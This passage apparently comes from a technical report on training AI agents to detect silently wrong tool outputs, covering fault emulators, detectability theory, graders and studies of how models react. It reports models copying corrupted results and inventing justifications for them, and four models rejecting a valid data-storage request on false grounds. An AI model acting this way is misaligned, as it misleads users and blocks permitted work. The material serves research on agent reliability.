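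| Whole episode | 380 | 120 | Nothing in these two tools |

How long faults last and how many sources they affect determine which habit the agent can learn. If every fault lasted only one call, training would reward repeating the call, which doesn't help when a cache returns the same old page for hours. If faults affect one source, the agent has to check another. If they affect every source for the whole episode, there may be no check that works, so the builder has to make sure beforehand that at least one does.

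RetryRealistic sets how persistent each type of fault is. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry has a 50 percent chance of success. Partial and malformed outputs stay that way no matter how often the agent repeats the call.

In Yang and colleagues' three designs, the faults last for the whole episode. The emulator stores each rewritten search result, so an agent that repeats a search gets the same text. If it rewords the search, it gets new results that support the same wrong answer. The sub-agent returns the same stored summary each time, and the code executor uses the same factor for every call on a problem. Since the agent usually has no other tool, it mostly has to rely on what it knows or can calculate itself.

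These designs make a fault last in two ways. The search tool and the sub-agent store the wrong output, whereas the code executor stores the rule that produced it. The difference matters when the agent can change the state. Suppose the stock tool has returned 412 instead of 142, and the agent then ships another 40 units, which leaves 102. If the emulator stored the output, the tool still returns 412, as a frozen cache would. If it stored the rule "add 270", the tool returns 372, like a counter that is off by a constant amount. Both results are reasonable, but some rules give implausible outputs once the state changes. Swapping the first two digits also turns 142 into 412, but it turns 102 into 012, so the stock would appear to drop from 412 to 12 after a shipment of 40.

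It helps to choose the cause of an error first and derive the tool outputs from it. An outdated cache in the stock tool makes only that tool wrong, while a missing second shipment in the database behind both tools makes the stock tool and the log wrong in the same way. A builder who corrupts each tool separately can easily produce a combination of outputs that no real malfunction would cause.

An emulator that has no record of its earlier answers will contradict itself by accident. In the simplest case, a program changes 142 to 412 in one response but doesn't store the change, so the next call returns 142 even though the builder wanted the fault to last. If the emulator is a language model, the second answer might be 395, because the model generates each response anew. The Simia emulator runs at a temperature of 1.0, a setting chosen to allow random variation. Its prompt includes the history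 of the run, so the model can look up what it returned before. If an emulator receives only a shortened history, the relevant line may be missing.

Such contradictions make training easier, but they teach the agent that wrong values change when it asks again. This is true of this emulator but may not be true of the tools the agent will use later.

### Errors that nobody planned

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model gets a tool's response wrong without being told to. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small simulated environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. For each call, the model was given the environment's complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. It had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored state. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the result of running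 the code.

All seven models that Liu and colleagues tested got the state right at least 99 percent of the time on the 100 calls that changed nothing. On the 300 calls that changed something, they got it right only 10 to 23 percent of the time. Scores ranged from 36 to 72 percent on calls with a single change, and no model exceeded 4 percent on calls with five. Liu and colleagues call this drop the state-change cliff. It isn't perfectly regular, because some calls with seven or more changes were easier. These calls repeated the same change, for example by blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

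The test was harsh in some respects. Between 23 and 28 percent of the failures with three or more changes involved a value that depends on the moment of execution, such as a timestamp, which no model could have predicted exactly. The models also answered without extended reasoning, although it didn't help much when Liu and colleagues allowed it. DeepSeek's share of correct states over all 400 calls rose from 32.5 to 39 percent, while GPT's stayed at 42. The test was generous in giving the models the current state and the tool's code, which an emulator such as Simia has to infer from a description and the history. Some of the groups were also very small, so their scores are less reliable.

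The visible reply was right much more often than the state. Five of the seven models gave exactly the right reply on 64 to 82 percent of the state-changing calls. The other two often left off the outer formatting, so their replies rarely matched. When a call should have made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four models still gave the correct reply 50 to 64 percent of the time. An agent that reads "shipment recorded" in such a case sees no sign of the error until a later call uses the wrong state.

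Many of these accidental errors resemble the deliberate ones:

- Models often left out new records. When a call should have both changed existing entries and added new ones, the additions were what they most often missed. In failures with three or more changes, they omitted new components in 68 to 79 percent of the cases that had any. In the warehouse, this would produce a shipment log with an entry missing.
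- Some models filled in a time from the old state where the real tool wrote the current one, which gives a stale value.
- Asked to analyse the shares of Toyota, one model returned an analysis of Toyota and an invented one of Sony.
- Four models rejected a valid request to store three wildlife observations. Three of them objected to latitudes such as 38.75, which are perfectly valid, and one claimed that the observations were duplicates made within a minute, when they were more than 11 days apart.

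The last case is an overt failure, although a false one. The others are silent, and they are worse for training than deliberate faults because the record of inserted faults doesn't include them. Suppose the agent ships 50 units and the emulator confirms this but omits the entry from the simulated log. The agent later compares that log with the stock count and reports that they disagree, which is what the training should teach. But the record has no fault for this episode, so the grader treats the report as false distrust and gives it a low reward, while an agent that never looked at the simulated log gets full marks.

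Even at a low error rate, an emulator's unplanned errors can outnumber the faults a builder inserts deliberately. If 2 percent of tool responses contain an unplanned silent error and an episode has ten calls, about 18 percent of episodes will contain at least one. A builder who inserts faults into 10 percent of episodes would have more episodes with unlabelled faults than with labelled ones. The 2 percent is illustrative, and given the results of *EnvSimBench*, the rate could be a good deal higher for tools that change several records at once.

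Liu and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to imitate tools. It predicted the state correctly in 45.3 percent of cases, compared with 42.3 percent for the best large model, but it did no better than the others in cases with five or more changes. An environment meant to teach checking is safer if a program keeps the state and computes the clean return, and a language model is used only for wording.

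### Are emulated faults realistic?

Kaynar and colleagues doubt that simulated tools can replace real software. They say such tools keep files as entries in a dictionary, return canned error messages and accept write commands without carrying them out, and so "produce neither the faults nor the ground truth needed" to study how agents recover. RetryRealistic therefore uses real files with real access permissions, real databases and a real command line, in a fresh sandbox for each run.

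Only some emulators have a ground truth. A customer record that Simia invents has no true version to compare with, but an emulator that runs a program on a stored database has a correct answer for every call. The environments in *EnvSimBench* work this way, so Liu and colleagues could grade the models without relying on a judge.

The real system produces only three of the nine fault types in RetryRealistic: denied permissions and, for web requests, network errors and missing authorisation. All three are overt failures. Partial success, the type closest to a silent wrong output, comes from software between the agent and the tool that alters the result, as an emulator does. The researchers acknowledge that the web server is also a mock-up that returns prepared data. Their objection is therefore strongest for error messages, where the exact text and behaviour of the operating system matter,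 and weaker for a stock count that is simply wrong.

Another advantage of real software is that agents can respond in ways the builder didn't think of. RetryRealistic normally prevents agents from changing the permissions on a file they can't read. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4 repaired the permissions itself, and its success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. (For Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, it rose only from 0 to 4.2 percent.) With silent faults, an agent that distrusts the stock tool might similarly open the underlying database file and count the shipments, but it could never learn to do so in an emulated warehouse without such a file.

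The evidence for emulation concerns ordinary training. The emulator did better than the real software on the office tasks. Li and colleagues, who built Simia, also compared training on equally large sets of example runs from real and simulated environments. The simulated runs worked about as well on two collections of tasks and better on a third, which consists of customer service for an airline and a shop. Adding more simulated runs improved the results further. But these tests scored agents on completing tasks with tools that work, so they don't show whether an agent trained on emulated faults would catch real ones. Li and colleagues also warn that the simulation may differ systematically from real deployments.

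The two approaches can be combined for silent faults. Yang and colleagues did this in their search experiment by taking genuine results from a live search service and altering only the answer. The agent then sees real formatting, clutter and irrelevant results, and the emulator only has to produce the error. This costs more than full emulation because each new query needs a real call, but storing results can reduce the number of calls.

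A builder can also copy errors from deployed software, such as the archive search that understated its matches or the people-search service that ignored a badly written filter. Researchers have documented when these errors occur, so the emulator can reproduce both the wrong text and how the errors behave over repeated calls.

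## When a corruption can be detected at all

Suppose the stock tool returns 380 when the warehouse holds 142 units, and the agent has no other tool. The agent can repeat the call, but if the fault lasts, the tool will return 380 every time. It would do the same if the warehouse really held 380 units. The agent has no way to tell the two cases apart, so training can't teach it to. Anyone training agents to cross-check therefore has to know, for each fault, whether any check available to the agent would expose it.

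### Two worlds

A wrong tool output is detectable in principle if some sequence of actions, permitted and within the agent's budget, would lead to different observations than it would in a world where every tool works and the same output is true. The agent has read the same text in both worlds, so if no such sequence exists, it cannot detect the fault and can only rely on its prior belief about how likely a fault was.

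For a reading of 380, the twin world is a warehouse that really has 380 units on the shelf, perhaps because the second shipment never left. It is not the real warehouse with a repaired stock tool, which would return 142. Those two readings are easy to tell apart, but the agent never sees both.

The same output can have many twins, which are fault-free worlds that would also produce it. If even one twin matches the faulty world under every action, the agent cannot detect the fault. To be sure that an agent could catch a fault, the builder needs a check whose result would be impossible in every twin. The shipment log provides one. If the warehouse started with 500 units and every tool works, the stock count must equal 500 minus the logged shipments. With logged shipments of 120 and 238, the count would have to be 142, so a count of 380 could not occur in any twin.

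Whether an agent can detect a corruption, and how easily, depends on what the environment allows it to do. Dip and colleagues built a test environment in which agents have to count the records in a 400-record catalogue that match certain conditions. The catalogue returns only the count, which makes it much harder to tell when the service has ignored a filter. If it also returned the records, an agent could read them and see the fault.

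Whether an agent can detect a corruption also depends on what it already knows. Control engineers have worked this out for attacks that falsify sensor readings in physical systems such as power grids. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, a 2015 paper, shows that an attack is undetectable exactly when the readings match those of an unattacked system that started in a different state. A detector with some information about the starting state can therefore catch attacks it would otherwise miss. In the warehouse, a stock count of 412 and logged shipments of 358 units are consistent if the warehouse started with 770 units, so only an agent that knows the starting count was 500 can detect the error.

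### The lowest achievable error

Often a check makes one world more likely without ruling out the other. Let *P* be the probability distribution of everything the agent might observe in the faulty world, and *Q* the distribution in the twin world, for a fixed plan of action. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|$$

where *t* runs over all possible transcripts. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript can occur in both worlds. If both worlds are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any agent can achieve with this plan is

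$$e_{\min} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

For each transcript, the agent's best guess is the world in which that transcript is more likely, so it errs with the smaller of the two probabilities. Adding up these smaller probabilities and halving the sum gives the formula. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) ties this limit to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that any test will sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap. The same expression appears in Le Cam's inequality, a standard tool for proving that no method can do better than a certain error rate. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives that inequality from a more general result. An agent can choose its plan, so its limit comes from the plan with the largest distance between the two distributions.

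Suppose the stock tool reads from a stale cache, and each repeated call has an independent 30 percent chance of returning the fresh count of 142. In the twin world, every call returns 380. After *n* repeats, the agent in the faulty world has a $0.7^n$ chance of having seen only 380, so the distance is $1 - 0.7^n$ and the lowest error is $0.7^n/2$.

| Repeated calls | Total variation distance | Lowest error rate |
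|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 24.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.4% |

If the cache never refreshes, the distance stays at 0 and the error stays at 50 percent, no matter how many calls the agent makes. Reading the full log would raise the distance to 1 in a single call.

In most training environments, faults are much rarer than correct outputs. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong and the distance is 0, an agent does best by trusting every output, which makes it wrong 10 percent of the time. With the leaky cache, one repeated call reduces this to 7 percent because the agent catches 30 percent of the faults. An agent that doubted everything would catch every fault but would wrongly doubt the 90 percent of outputs that are correct.

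### Detecting, correcting and reporting

An agent can detect a fault without knowing the right value. Sun and colleagues distinguish three tasks: recognising that something has failed, working out which tool caused it, and choosing a way to recover. An agent may recognise a failure but have no way to identify the tool or recover.

Error-detecting codes, which computers use to protect stored and transmitted data, show that correcting an error takes more evidence than detecting one. The simplest code stores the same value several times. If two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, but there is no way to tell which. With three copies, the majority value is correct as long as at most one copy is wrong. More generally, *n* copies reveal an error as long as at least one copy is still correct, but a majority vote recovers the value only if more than half are correct. Each additional error that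 the vote must correct requires two more copies.

A similar gap appears in control engineering. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) has separate theorems for noticing an attack and for identifying which components the attacker controls. In the simplest setting, whether a detector can identify an attack on *k* components depends on sets of up to about 2*k* components, because attacks on two different sets of *k* components can produce the same readings.

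In the warehouse, the stock tool returns 380, while the log and a third source, such as the carrier's delivery records, both imply 142. If at most one source is wrong, the stock is 142. But a third source only helps if it fails independently of the others. If the third source were instead a sales dashboard that reads from the stock tool's cache, it would also show 380, and two of the three sources would agree on the wrong figure.

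Agents can sometimes judge which of two conflicting sources is wrong because they know something about how tools fail. The figure of 380 is exactly the stock before the second shipment, so a stale cache would explain it. For the log to be wrong instead, it would have to contain an invented shipment of 238 units. Most people would reasonably believe the log, but they would be relying on a judgement about which fault is more common, and they could be mistaken.

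A fault can be detectable without being correctable, and the agent can then still help by reporting it. A fault is safely reportable if the agent's evidence justifies calling the value uncertain and the task allows the agent to stop after reporting that. If a manager asked for the stock level, a good answer would be "The stock tool shows 380, but the shipments imply 142, so someone should count the shelf." That answer wouldn't satisfy a customer who needs a binding yes or no within a minute, although the agent could still decline or hold the order.

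An undetectable fault is not safely reportable in this sense. The agent could warn about the figure of 380, but it would have to give the same warning in the twin world, where 380 is correct and the warning is false distrust.

A system that can detect a fault may still be unable to correct it, and trying can introduce new errors. Dip and colleagues tested a system that recalculated a count by another method whenever a consistency check failed. On 216 tasks with new types of faults, 49 of its repairs were wrong but labeled as verified. In at least 14 of these cases, the original count had been correct.

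### The warehouse cases

The agent knows the warehouse started with 500 units. Its only check is to subtract the logged shipments from 500 and compare the result with the number the stock tool returns. The true stock is 142 in every row.

| Stock tool | Log | Stock implied by the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 (stale) | 120, 238 | 142 | Conflict |
| 412 (corrupted) | 120, 238 | 142 | Conflict |
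| 142 (correct) | 120 (truncated) | 380 | Conflict |
| 412 (corrupted) | 120 (truncated) | 380 | Conflict, and both figures are wrong |
| 380 (stale) | 120 (truncated) | 380 | Agreement on the wrong figure |

The full log shows that both 380 and 412 are wrong. An agent can detect a stale count if the log is complete, and a truncated log if the count is current, but when both occur together, the two sources agree. The last row looks exactly like the data from a warehouse that has made only one shipment. An agent that checks the log is right to do so, but the check makes it more confident in a wrong number.

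When 412 appears next to a truncated log that yields 380, the agent can tell that something is wrong, but neither figure is right. An agent that has learned to believe the log whenever the two disagree would report 380. The best answer is to report the conflict.

An agent that always believes the log will also be wrong when the stock tool is correct and the log is truncated. It sees 142 from the tool and 380 from the log, and it can't tell whether the log has lost an entry or the tool has returned a corrupted value. If the builder never inserts corrupted values, the log must have lost an entry, and the agent can infer that 142 is right. Whether the agent can correct a fault therefore depends on which other faults could have occurred in that episode.

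If two tools each fail independently in 10 percent of episodes, both fail in only 1 percent. But if both faults come from the same cause, such as a database that never recorded the second shipment, they always occur together, and checking the tools against each other gives no protection. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* shows similarly that monitors using only readings from a single moment can't detect any attack that changes the state of the system itself, because the readings remain consistent with each other.

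### Probing a tool with a known answer

An agent can sometimes detect a tool's fault using only that tool. For example, it can test Yang and colleagues' number-scaling code executor by running a program whose output it already knows, such as `print(100)`. A working executor prints 100 in every twin world, but one with a factor of 1.25 prints 125, so a single call fully distinguishes the two worlds.

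The agent can also correct the fault, because the emulator uses the same factor for every call on a problem. If an earlier program printed 177.5, the agent can divide by 1.25 to get 142. If the emulator drew a new factor for each call, the probe would still reveal the fault, but the agent couldn't use the result to correct the earlier output. The agent could also avoid the fault by having its program print the answer in words, since the emulator only alters numbers.

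The probe has to be well chosen. `print(0)` returns 0 whatever the factor is, so it proves nothing.

Known-answer probes work here because the fault affects every input. If the stock tool has a stale record for only one product, an agent that tests it on another product whose stock it already knows will get the right number and may be falsely reassured. The search tool in the same study poses a similar problem because its rewriting model changes only what bears on the question. An agent that tested the tool by searching for an unrelated fact would probably get a correct answer.

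### Sources of evidence

Sun and colleagues list several clues to silent errors, including conflicts between tools, conflicts between different kinds of input such as images and text, and inconsistent answers over repeated trials. In easier cases, a tool's own confidence score may give the error away, if the score is reliable. For an agent that works with text, the main sources of evidence fail under different conditions:

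| Evidence | What it can expose | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | A change to one part of an output | A fault that changes all parts together, however briefly it lasts |
| Timestamps and totals | Old data, missing entries | Missing timestamps, recalculated totals |
| A repeated call | A fault that lasts for one call | A fault that lasts longer in the same source |
| An independent tool | A fault in one source, even if it lasts all episode | A fault in the data behind both tools |
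| The agent's own knowledge | Values that contradict what it knows | Plausible values about things it doesn't know |

#### Consistency within one tool

When an agent checks an output against itself, its ability to detect a corruption depends on whether the fault left some part of the output unchanged. This check doesn't require another call, so it doesn't matter how long the fault lasts.

Further calls to the same tool can reveal more. For instance, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't should equal the total. Dip and colleagues use this rule to catch ignored filters, but they also describe faults it misses. In one, the service matches any value that begins with the search term instead of only exact matches, so a search for "tumor" also counts records labelled "tumor-adjacent". The service excludes those records when it counts everything else, so the two numbers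 still add up. A working service would return the same counts from a catalogue in which the extra records really were labelled "tumor". That catalogue is the twin world, and these counts can't rule it out, however many the agent requests.

Missing records are harder to catch than wrong ones. If a search returns a record that doesn't meet the filter, the agent can see the mistake by reading the record. To notice that a search left out a record, the agent needs a total to check the results against, another way to get the same data, or prior knowledge that the record exists.

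#### Repeated calls

Repeating a tool call only helps against temporary faults. Dip and colleagues tested this on ToolMaze, a collection of multi-step tasks with faulty tools. When a fault affected only the first call to a tool, sending every call twice and keeping the second answer raised the success rate from 39.9 to 60.4 percent. When the fault affected every call, the rate rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 percent.

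*Don't Blindly Trust It* found a similar contrast with misleading search results. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, and was scored on how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. It scored 44.8 with accurate results and 22.3 with no results. It scored 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches could return accurate ones, but 9.5 when every search returned plausible but wrong pages. The agent could recover when the right evidence was still available, but when the fault persisted, it would have done better without the tool.

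A changed answer doesn't prove there was a fault either. If the stock tool returns 380 and then 142, the first reading may have been stale, or a shipment of 238 units may have left between the two calls. The time of the shipment in the log would show which happened. Changes in live data can also hide a fault. One of the checks by Dip and colleagues changes a filter's value, because the count should stay the same if the service ignores the filter. On a live database of wildlife observations, four wrong counts passed this check because the total happened to change slightly between the two queries.

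#### Independent tools

A second tool is the best defence against a fault that persists in the first one, but the agent has to know or find out whether the two are independent. A stock tool, a sales dashboard and a monthly report may all read from one database despite their different names and formats. Conversely, two calls to the same tool can be partly independent if they use different data. For example, a request for the shipment history might go to the original records even if a request for the current count goes to a cache.

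A cross-check can itself return a wrong result. In one of the faults that Dip and colleagues inserted, the service ignored the word "not" in a query. The original count could be correct, but the follow-up query for records that don't meet the condition returned the wrong number, so the check failed. An agent that took this failure as proof that the original count was wrong could have rejected a correct answer.

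#### The agent's own knowledge

A faulty tool can't change what a model learned before the task began. That knowledge is valuable when a fault lasts for the whole episode, as in Yang and colleagues' search experiment, where every new search supports the same wrong answer and the altered results keep their original web domains. An agent that already knows who the German chancellor is can check the results against evidence that the emulator can't alter.

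But a model's knowledge also goes stale. A model whose training data ended while Olaf Scholz was in office would remember him as the German chancellor, and a stale search result would seem to confirm it. The stale count and the truncated log mislead in the same way. If the search correctly returns somebody else, the result conflicts with the model's memory, as a wrong result might.

The hardest case in that study is the sub-agent that summarises documents, because the agent never sees the source text and asking again returns the same summary. For famous papers and novels, the agent can compare the summary with what it remembers. For the 15 papers published after the models' training data ended, it can only judge whether the summary sounds plausible. A false claim that fits the rest of the summary is nearly undetectable. Repeating such a claim is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent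 would check if it could. The agent could still, however, state that the claim comes from a summary it could not verify.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, getting an agent to reject bad evidence helped only when it had something reliable to fall back on. Scores without search results give a rough idea of how reliable a model's own knowledge is. GPT-4o scored 52.7, so it fairly often had a decent answer left after rejecting a bad result, while Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9.

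### Rules for building an emulator

A builder can guarantee detectability by storing a reference check with every fault. This is a sequence of permitted calls that exposes the fault, together with the rule that the results break. For the stale count, the reference check is to read the full shipment log, and the rule is that the stock equals 500 minus the shipments. The emulator should test it before using the fault:

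```
For each planned fault:
    build a twin state in which the wrong output is true
    run the reference check with the fault switched on
    run the same check on the twin state with no faults
    reject the fault if the observations are the same,
        if the faulty run doesn't break the rule,
        or if the twin run does
    reject the fault if the check needs more calls than remain
    record whether the check also reveals the true value
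```

The twin run, in which all the tools work, protects against two mistakes. If the observations are the same in both runs, the check can't expose the fault. If the rule also fails in the twin run, the rule is wrong and would teach the agent to distrust correct outputs.

The check may use only calls the agent can make. A builder with database access can always find out that the stock is 142, but that doesn't show that the agent could.

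At least one source that the check relies on has to stay clean, in both its interface and its underlying data, for as long as the agent might need it. If the emulator corrupts the database from which the log is generated, the log is no longer independent, even if the log tool is unchanged. When an episode contains several faults, the builder has to run each reference check with all of them active, because one fault can hide another. For example, a check that detects a stale count by comparing it with the complete log can fail if a second fault truncates the log.

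The agent must also have enough calls left to run the check after the fault appears. In the tests by Dip and colleagues, verifying a count with three conditions takes six extra queries, and an agent that ran them itself would use six of its 16 turns. That agent could detect a fault that appeared on the second turn, but not one that appeared on the fifteenth. A limit of 10 calls may also prevent detection if the shipment log runs to 40 pages and each call returns one page. The builder can add calls, insert the fault earlier or provide a source that takes fewer calls to check, such as a search function for the log.

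When a fault is detectable but not correctable, the grader has to give credit for a justified report of uncertainty. Otherwise the agent can score only by guessing. Dip and colleagues sort answers into correct, wrong and unknown, which at least separates an honest "cannot be determined" from a false number. For training, the agent should also have to name the conflict behind its report, such as the tool showing 412 when the log implies 380. An agent that declares every count uncertain hasn't detected anything, because it would give the same report in the twin world.

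These rules work best when a program computes the tool outputs from a stored state, because the builder can then make the twin by editing a few records. With free text such as news articles, a twin would require rewriting every related page, so it is probably easier to keep one unaltered article that states the right answer and confirm that the agent's search tool can find it.

### Faults that no check can expose

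Software testers face a version of this problem in mutation testing. To measure how good a set of tests is, they make copies of a program, each with a small deliberate change, and count how many of these mutants the tests detect. Some, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program on every input, so no test can detect them. Suppose a program contains the line "if stock is less than 0, set it to 0", and the mutant has "less than or equal to 0" instead. The two differ only when the stock is 0, and then the mutant sets it to 0, which changes nothing.

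Equivalent mutants lower the score. If 20 of 100 mutants are equivalent, a perfect set of tests catches 80, and someone who doesn't know about the 20 will think the tests are incomplete. Undetectable faults lower an agent's detection rate in the same way, so a builder should count them separately.

No general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way. In a small emulator, a program may be able to try every sequence of calls. With 10 possible calls and a budget of five calls, there are 100,000 sequences. Free-text queries allow far too many sequences to try. A reference check avoids the problem because one successful check proves that a fault is detectable, though the builder still can't classify faults for which no check has been found.

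Unlike an equivalent mutant, which is harmless because the changed program does exactly what the original did, an undetectable tool fault may do a great deal of harm. The agent sees the same output whether or not the stock is really there, but a customer who orders 200 units will still find out that only 142 exist. The closer parallel to an equivalent mutant is a fault that fires without changing the output, such as one that tries to drop rows from a table with a single row.

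Real tools sometimes fail in ways that no available check would reveal, so testing an agent only on detectable faults would underestimate how often it will be wrong in practice. This is a good reason to include undetectable faults when estimating that error rate. They are of little use for teaching an agent to check, because checking for them doesn't change the outcome.

An agent can still respond sensibly to faults it can't detect by weighing the consequences of acting on a wrong output. Suppose an agent uses a stock tool to decide whether to accept orders, and accepting earns 1 unit of profit if the item is in stock but loses 20 if it isn't. Accepting is worthwhile only if the chance that the tool's count is wrong is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent. If the agent knows the tool is wrong 2 percent of the time, it should accept; at 10 percent, it should decline or ask someone to check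 the shelf. The agent therefore needs an accurate estimate of how often the tool fails, which it won't get from a training environment that injects faults at an artificially high rate.

A more awkward objection is that if a check exists for every corruption in training, agents may learn that a check always exists. An agent trained this way might keep searching for a contradiction until it runs out of calls. It might also conclude that an output must be right once it has passed the usual check, which is guaranteed in the training environment but not elsewhere. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong after deployment and the check catches only three quarters of them, about 2.7 percent of the outputs that pass will be wrong. That error rate is modest for a stock report, but it could be serious for a payment or a medical dose.

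The builder can reduce this risk without giving up reference checks. Most episodes should have no fault, so that the agent learns to stop checking when the evidence agrees. Some should have faults that the agent can detect but not correct, so that it learns to finish by reporting the problem when it can't find the true value. A few can have no second source, with a grader that looks at what the agent claims. The grader should give "The stock tool shows 380, and I had no other source to compare it with" the same score whether or not the tool is faulty, because the statement is accurate either way. It should mark down "I have verified that the stock is 380" even when the figure is right.

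## How agents treat silently wrong outputs without special training

Suppose the stock tool gives the warehouse agent a count of 380 when the true count is 142, and the shipment log would show the error. The agent can respond in four ways. It can notice a problem, for example by writing that 380 looks too high. It can gather evidence by opening the log. It can correct its answer to 142. It can also tell the user that the tool returned a wrong count.

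These behaviours don't always occur together. One agent may see that 380 conflicts with the log and report it anyway. Another may read the log for an unrelated reason and report 142 without realising that the stock tool was wrong. Its answer is right, but nobody learns that the tool needs repair.

Most studies measure only one or two of the four, and every measure misses something:

| Behaviour | How researchers measure it | What the measure can miss |
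|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Doubts in the agent's text, or a direct question about whether an output is right | Doubts that the agent doesn't write down |
| Gathering evidence | Repeated or additional tool calls | The reason for the call |
| Correcting | Whether the final answer is right, or whether it contains the wrong value | Right answers that come from luck or memory |
| Telling the user | Warnings in the final answer | Warnings too vague to act on |

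### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues' 2024 calculator experiment used models that are now old, but it already distinguished correcting a wrong output from noticing one. The researchers generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The five models did not call the calculator themselves. Their prompts included its corrupted result and an instruction to refer to it, so they could check the result only by redoing the calculation.

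With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to 23 percent of the equations and GPT-4 to 76 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised these figures to 46 and 86 percent. With a broken calculator, models did up to 47 percent worse than with no calculator. They often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it.

In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject each of 600 results, half of which were correct. GPT-3.5 judged 79 percent correctly, so it must have rejected at least 58 percent of the wrong results, even if it accepted every correct one. It therefore recognised many errors that it would have copied into an answer.

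Models spotted a wrong result more easily when more of its characters had changed, and the arithmetic size of the error mattered much less. For example, changing 123 to 119 replaces two characters, while changing it to −123 adds only one, even though the second error is far larger (246 versus 4). All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million. A model doesn't always need to know the right answer to notice a wrong one, since the larger models also spotted most errors in equations they couldn't solve.

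Sun and colleagues repeated the accept-or-reject test with real errors from a household robot's software. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at a picture and judged either the robot's next action or its labels for the objects in view. They were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Without step-by-step reasoning or a warning about errors, GPT-4o scored 43 on actions and 68 on labels. Realistic errors were therefore considerably harder to judge than a calculator's, even when the model was asked to look for them.

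### Noticing an error during a task

In ordinary work, nobody asks an agent whether each tool result is correct. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested whether agents notice errors while working on another task. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In each faulty trial, one tool call failed, and later calls worked normally. Silent faults changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The instructions told the agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, but did not mention wrong data.

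A separate language model then read the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether there had been a fault. It judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A normal result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| An error because of a renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
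| An error because the tool was missing | 273 | 91.2% |
| A timeout | 379 | 91.6% |

The three explicit errors call for different responses, but agents noticed them almost equally often, at a combined rate of 91.3 percent. Timeouts and wrong values make the fairest comparison, because both typically occurred at the second step. Agents seem to react mainly to the error message. To catch a wrong value, they would have to check it against something else, such as the size of the tank when the reported amount of fuel is more than it can hold.

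Agents reacted to 58.8 percent of wrong values, but they also reported problems after more than a quarter of successful calls, so some of those reactions probably had nothing to do with the error. If one in ten tool results were wrong and these rates held, about four in five of the agents' reactions would follow a correct result. Some of these reactions would be justified, because the environments also had genuine problems. The estimate for wrong values is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 45.7 to 71.2 percent. The judge was imperfect too, agreeing with a human on 85.9 percent of the 92 trials that both had coded.

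The evidence is less clear on whether extended reasoning helps an agent notice wrong outputs. The six models formed three pairs, each with one version that reasons at length before responding and one that doesn't. Across all faults, the reasoning versions treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two versions completed the tasks about equally well. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in noticing. The result for Claude depended on the statistical model, and DeepSeek's reasoning version sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

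Other experiments suggest that reasoning does help. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of runs that ended in a wrong or unsupported claim rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, although the share of correct answers stayed the same. Yang and colleagues found that extended reasoning made both sizes of Qwen3 they tested less likely to repeat a believable wrong output from any of the three tools. For the larger model, the rate with the code executor fell from 37.9 to 19.2 percent.

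These findings may be compatible because the experiments measured different behaviours. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* counted only doubts the agent expressed, so an agent that distrusted a value and avoided it without saying so would count as not having noticed. The other two experiments examined the final answer.

### Looking for more evidence

Every task in RetryRealistic, the environment with real files and databases, has an alternative route to the answer, so an agent that suspects a query result is incomplete can look elsewhere. Few agents seem to have been suspicious enough even to repeat the call. In 554 of the 609 runs with a partial or malformed output (91 percent), the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Of those 554 runs, 27.8 percent ended in a wrong or unsupported claim.

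Agents rarely repeated the call, although repeating it would not have fixed these faults, which last for the whole run. The low retry rate is still informative, because Kaynar and colleagues found that false claims were more common after few retries than after many. When a call failed visibly and persistently, agents that retried it three or more times made false claims in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried it at most once. Most wrong answers came from agents that had accepted an output on first reading, which the researchers call silent ingestion.

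In the code-executor experiment, Yang and colleagues found that nearly every model made more tool calls when the outputs were corrupted than when they were correct. This suggests that the models had noticed something, but the extra calls often couldn't help, because rerunning the same program gives the same wrong number, which looks like confirmation.

Counting repeated calls is a crude way to measure checking. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 22.2 percent of silent faults, but only 0.8 percent of the trials had three identical calls in a row. Some of the other repeated calls may have been checks, but an agent booking three hotels would produce the same pattern.

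#### When there is a second page

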